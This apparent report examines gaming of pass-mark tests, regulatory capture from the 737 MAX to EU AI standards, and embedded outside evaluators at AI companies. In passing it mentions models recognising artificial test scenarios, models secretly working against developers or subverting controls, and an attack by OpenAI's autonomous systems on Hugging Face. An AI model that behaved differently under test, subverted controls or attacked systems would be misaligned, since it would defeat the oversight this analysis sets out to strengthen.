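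Here *k* is the number of mistakes, and C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which scenarios they fall in. The agent therefore passes about 29% of the time. If the developer may try five times, with fresh scenarios each time, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.71⁵, or about 82%, even if the developer never tunes the agent or sees the scenarios in advance.

A public register of attempts removes most of this advantage. If the certifier adds up all five results instead of accepting the best one, the agent needs 475 correct answers out of 500 and has about a 4% chance of getting them. Adding up the results works only if the agent stays the same between attempts. A developer who has fixed a real fault deserves a new test, so someone has to decide which changes are large enough to justify one.

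Another remedy is to apply the pass mark to a confidence bound instead of the raw score, as Saparning proposes for safety-critical uses. At 95% confidence, an agent can pass with at most one mistake in 100 scenarios, or 38 in 1,000.

| Rule | Agent with a true rate of 93%, one attempt | The same agent, best of five attempts | Agent with a true rate of 97%, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 correct out of 100 | 29% | 82% | 92% |
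| 99 correct out of 100 | 0.6% | 3% | 19% |
| 962 correct out of 1,000 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.05% | About 94% |

The last column shows that on a test of 100 scenarios, the confidence bound rejects a good agent four times out of five. A test of 1,000 scenarios solves this, but somebody has to write and check the additional 900.

### Hidden tests and open records

Besides adding paperwork, a register that makes every poor result public may lead some companies to stop submitting early versions of their models to outsiders, who could have found faults before release. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time, though they accept that companies have good reasons to test unfinished models privately. A register also can't cover the practice tests that a company runs on its own computers.

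Keeping the scenarios secret, or drawing them at random from a very large pool, makes it harder to tune an agent to the test. But a developer that fails a secret test can't tell whether the agent or the scoring was at fault. This is a serious drawback, given that Zhu and colleagues found faults in tests that leading companies used. They found these faults because they could examine the tests. A certifier could publish each set of scenarios after using it, so that outsiders could check the scoring, but it would then need a new set every time. Europe's road test is a useful compromise, because the rules for a valid trip are public but the trip itself varies.

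Secrecy doesn't prevent test recognition, since a model can recognise a scenario as artificial without having seen it before.

### Changes to the limit

Some changes to a limit are corrections, like the drone committee's cut from 700 to 450 feet, and others are concessions to the industry. To help outsiders tell them apart, a regulator could require separate figures for measurement error and for any concession, and an expiry date for the concession. It could also publish results under both the old and new limits for a while.

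These rules make it slower to correct a limit that really is wrong. Requiring legislation, as the General Court did for the conformity factor, makes correction slower still. AI models change every few months, so a mistaken threshold could stay in force for several generations of models.

### Checks in service and withdrawal of approval

Checks on products already in use are the best defence against a system that behaves differently in tests. Under the European regulation, the road limits apply throughout a car's normal life. According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research body, a 2018 regulation also requires EU countries and the Commission to check cars after approval.

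For an AI agent, a certifier could draw a random sample of real jobs from the developer's records and count the same kinds of failure as in the test. In the example above, 10,000 test jobs would contain about 28 losses of data and 10,000 real jobs about 100. That difference is far too large to be chance, though the certifier would need to allow for real jobs being easier or harder than the test jobs. This method detects harm only after it has happened. The records also contain users' private data, and the people who check them need to be independent of the developer.

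Checks in service have little effect unless the regulator can withdraw approval. For cars, this is slow and expensive. The EPA and California approved the first modification for Volkswagen's diesel cars in January 2017, almost 16 months after the accusation, and were still approving others in July 2018. A developer can replace an agent in hours, but a hospital or bank that has built its work around the agent may need longer to switch. Requiring developers to keep the last approved version available would reduce the disruption, unless that version has the same fault.

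Regulators may also hesitate to admit that they approved something dangerous. In November 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that approved environmental associations can challenge the approval of cars with defeat devices (Agence Europe, *Dieselgate, CJEU confirms that an approved environmental association is entitled to challenge*). A similar right to challenge the certification of AI agents would let outside groups act when the certifier doesn't, but it would also expose developers to lawsuits over agents that had passed every test.

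## Industry influence over the numbers, from the 737 MAX to AI standards, 2018 to 2026

A company that can influence its regulator doesn't have to game the test. Regulatory capture means shaping rules or their enforcement to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971 by arguing that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit.

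Relying on an industry's expertise is different from being captured by it, and regulators can rarely avoid it. Most people who know the range of a small radar work for companies that sell radars. In their 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss therefore ask for more evidence of capture than signs of closeness between regulator and industry. An investigator should say what the public interest required, then show that the rule moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry intended this and worked for it.

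By that test, a committee full of company engineers proves little. Stronger evidence is a case where a regulator's own specialists object to a company's position, nobody answers them with data or analysis, and the company gets its way. Outsiders should also be able to check the reason for a number. The drone committee had a reason for cutting 700 feet to 450, and NASA researchers published the effect on risk. In Europe, by contrast, measurement error explained only part of the conformity factor.

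Industry can also influence regulators without lobbying them. The legal scholar James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for what happens when regulators adopt an industry's assumptions because they share its training and social circles. This is harder to prove because nobody has to intend it.

### How the 737 MAX's software kept a mild rating

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal tail. On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX down repeatedly until the plane crashed, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines crash on 10 March 2019 began the same way and killed 157.

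Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". The rating determines which FAA threshold applies, so a lower rating loosens the limit without any change to the thresholds. A major failure may occur about once per 100,000 flight hours, or 30 times a year in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. If Boeing had classed the activation as "catastrophic", the limit for the same fleet would have been about one in 330 years. That rating would also have prevented Boeing from relying on one sensor, because under FAA rules no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

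The rating was based on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within about four seconds. The US House Transportation Committee reported in September 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and called the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that Boeing had tested the assumption without reproducing the false alarms that a failed sensor also sets off.

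MCAS then became more powerful. The original version worked only at high speed, needed two kinds of sensor to agree, and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped one kind of sensor and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees for each activation. The software could also activate again after a pilot had corrected it. Boeing kept the "major" rating for this more powerful version.

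### What the FAA saw

The FAA lets some manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The FAA's test pilots knew that MCAS had changed, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they had been unaware of the change.

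Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. In 2016 a Boeing pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

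After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came three months after the estimate.

### Whether delegation was to blame

The official reviews disagreed about delegation. The House committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight". It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary considered the delegation system effective and recommended improving it.

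An international panel of aviation authorities took a position between the two in October 2019. It found that extensive delegation doesn't in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged, but that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. This account seems the most convincing, because the FAA could not have reviewed a change its engineers didn't know about, however many it employed.

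Delegation also has a practical defence. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that ending it would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Manufacturers' engineers also know their own designs better than a visiting inspector can.

MCAS is an imperfect example of capture because a regulator deceived by a company is not knowingly serving it. Two other episodes fit better. FAA specialists wanted more protection for the 737 MAX's rudder cables against debris from a broken engine, but FAA managers accepted Boeing's position over their objections. In October 2018, about three weeks before the Lion Air crash, Congress passed a law that made it harder for the FAA to keep certification work in-house instead of delegating it to manufacturers. Boeing and others had lobbied for such changes.

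The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, a reform law passed in December 2020, kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA now approves the company employees who act for it, and companies that interfere with their work can face fines. Manufacturers must disclose systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. For critical features, the FAA must check the assumptions about pilots' reactions before delegating approval.

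### The committee behind the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". This phrase is as vague as "well clear", and the EU has likewise left the technical content to standards, which the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write. Their joint committee on AI is called JTC 21. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's official journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the requirements it covers.

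The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to make the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Small groups would finish the most delayed drafts, and drafts approved in a public enquiry could skip the usual final vote. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply in August 2026. They would instead apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and by August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products.

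Skipping the final vote saves months, but it removes a chance for people who lost an argument during drafting to block the standard. This matters more if one side dominates the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 in January 2025. It classed 55% as representatives of companies or consultancies and 9% as civil society.

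CEN and CENELEC defend their system on the grounds that national standards bodies, not companies, vote on the standards. These bodies consult interested parties at home before voting, and anyone can comment on a draft through them. The EU also pays for consumer groups and trade unions to take part, although they have no vote. These are real protections, but a charity with one AI specialist can't afford to send engineers to every drafting meeting the way a large company can.

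The headcount shows who could influence the standards, but not whether they weakened any requirement. The law requires developers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is but sets no minimum, so developers choose their own unless a standard supplies one.

### Public standards and private certificates for agents

NIST, the US government's measurement and standards agency, has no power to regulate AI agents. In February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work with other software, and research on agents' security and identity. Taxpayers pay for NIST's part, but the companies that sell agents stand to profit most directly, because customers can adopt agents more easily if the agents all connect in the same way.

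The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that raised $15 million in 2025, maintains a private standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. A developer seeking certification pays for the audit and testing, and uses the result to reassure customers. The company also offers insurance for agents.

A certifier that depends on fees has a reason to pass its customers. Insurance partly corrects this, because an insurer loses money when an agent it has approved causes damage. But the policy limits how much the insurer can lose. If an agent with $50 million of cover does $500 million of damage to strangers, the insurer pays only a tenth of it, so it has little reason to pay for tests aimed at the largest disasters.

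Certification can also decide who may compete. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies agents that use a person's existing account on a platform, for example to shop or book travel. In the model, the user, the agent's developer and the platform each invest before they bargain over the gains.

In a simplified example with two sides, the user and the developer together spend 60 on adapting an agent to a shopping site, and its use there creates 100 of value. If the site can block the agent, it can wait until they have spent the money and then demand half the value. That would leave them with 50, less than they spent, so they never build the agent. If the law protects the agent's access and the pair could get 80 without the site's cooperation, they bargain only over the remaining 20. They get half of that, which brings their total to 90 and makes the investment worthwhile.

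Unconditional access is also a problem because the developer doesn't bear all the costs of privacy leaks or overloaded servers. Zhang and Xu therefore favour "certified delegation", which gives an agent protected access if it meets verifiable requirements, such as clear user authorisation, complete records and limits on how often it contacts the site. The platform can refuse agents that don't meet them. In the paper's simulations, this arrangement loses less value than giving either side full control, but they use illustrative figures and don't estimate the losses in any real dispute.

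Companies would have reason to influence a pass mark of this kind. A platform with its own agent would gain from requirements that rivals find expensive to meet, while independent developers would gain from requirements too weak to protect anyone else. In November 2025 Amazon, which has its own shopping assistant, sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shops on Amazon for users, complaining that the agent disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Certification could settle whether such an agent is safe, but only if neither company controls the requirements.

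### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

For the most capable AI models, evaluators chosen by the developers now do some of the work that an FAA inspector does for aircraft. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let evaluators work inside the company and publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators under a White House accord.

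Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the negotiations that followed, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators as they worked. The difficulty is real, because details of how a company trains a model can be both valuable to competitors and essential for judging the model's risks.

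On 15 October Anthropic announced it was giving a team from METR employee-like access. The team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a veto, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require the team to remove certain sensitive findings. Newer evaluators have less freedom, as Anthropic acknowledges approving their reports, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

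OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lets the company redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the access fell well short of what Altman had promised. The table compares the arrangements.

| Evaluator | Host | Subject | Main terms |
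|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Six staff with employee-like access; no veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six staff for four months; two public reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within that run |
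| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some publication |

An evaluator's right to explain what is missing from its report may be as important as its right to publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these rights "meta-transparency".

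METR has already used a similar right. Its November assessment of Anthropic's progress, from which the company redacted most of the key evidence, includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Eight months earlier, METR had run a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. By contrast, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from that pilot states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing further that mattered to the conclusions. Readers could therefore judge how much to discount each report, though they still could not check the redacted evidence.

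Disclosing the limits on evaluators' access does not loosen them. At OpenAI, Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees on an approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that standards for this work do not exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

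By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of the assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access and an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. If Meinke is right, Apollo could not do the assessment it announced. One claim it was supposed to check is that models have not tried to subvert controls during internal use, and training records contain little evidence about that.

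### Who pays the evaluators

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had free use of Anthropic's models for its November assessment but took no payment from the company. The work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks.

Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate its models. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. The specialist unit that does the evaluations could still depend heavily on the contract. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that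 Anthropic itself prefers pooled or government funding.

Refusing payment doesn't remove every tie between an evaluator and AI companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, partly because METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Kwak's theory describes this kind of closeness, but METR's conduct is some evidence against the theory. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models might have crossed a threshold, shortly before the company sold shares to the public.

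### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out.

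The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. According to NPR, he had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

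Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator something important. To judge between them, an outsider would need to see the messages, the policy, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches that didn't involve an evaluator. Either way, other employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator now have a strong reason to say less, and evaluators rely on employees to point out things they wouldn't have thought to ask about.

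### Safeguards against capture

Opposing interests help only if they have enough power to affect the decision. The pilots' union could record its objection in the drone committee but could not make the committee adopt its demand. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards bodies, suggests that no single interest group should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee writing a safety standard. JTC 21's companies and consultancies, at 55%, would exceed that limit if they counted as one group, though makers and buyers of AI often want different things. Giving opposing interests more power slows the work, and a group with a veto can use it to protect its own members rather than the public.

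If Boeing had had to publish its assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, along with its simulator results, airline pilots could have challenged it before the 737 MAX carried passengers. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop AI safety standards while relying on opaque judgment, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Some training details will have to stay secret, but a rule could still require companies to publish the source of each threshold, the evidence against it and any change since the last version.

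Who chooses the tester matters more than who pays for the tests. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Large US banks pay for much of their own supervision, but the regulator sets the fees, and the banks can't dismiss an examiner whose findings they dislike. Even so, a regulator can come to depend on a bank's fees. The Office of Thrift Supervision got more than a tenth of its revenue from one savings bank, Washington Mutual, which then failed. Congress abolished the office after the 2008 financial crisis. A fund that collects from every AI developer and assigns evaluators itself would be harder for any one company to influence.

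The safeguard AI most clearly lacks is the power to refuse approval. After the second 737 MAX crash, China's regulator grounded the aircraft within a day, and the FAA followed two days later. The aircraft could not carry passengers in the United States again until the FAA approved Boeing's changes 20 months later. No evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI can block a release. Governments that test models by invitation have the same problem. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI safety institute.

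OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. That may well be true today, but it is a reason to hire or borrow evaluators. The FAA also relies on Boeing's engineers for most of the detailed work, but it can still refuse to certify the aircraft.
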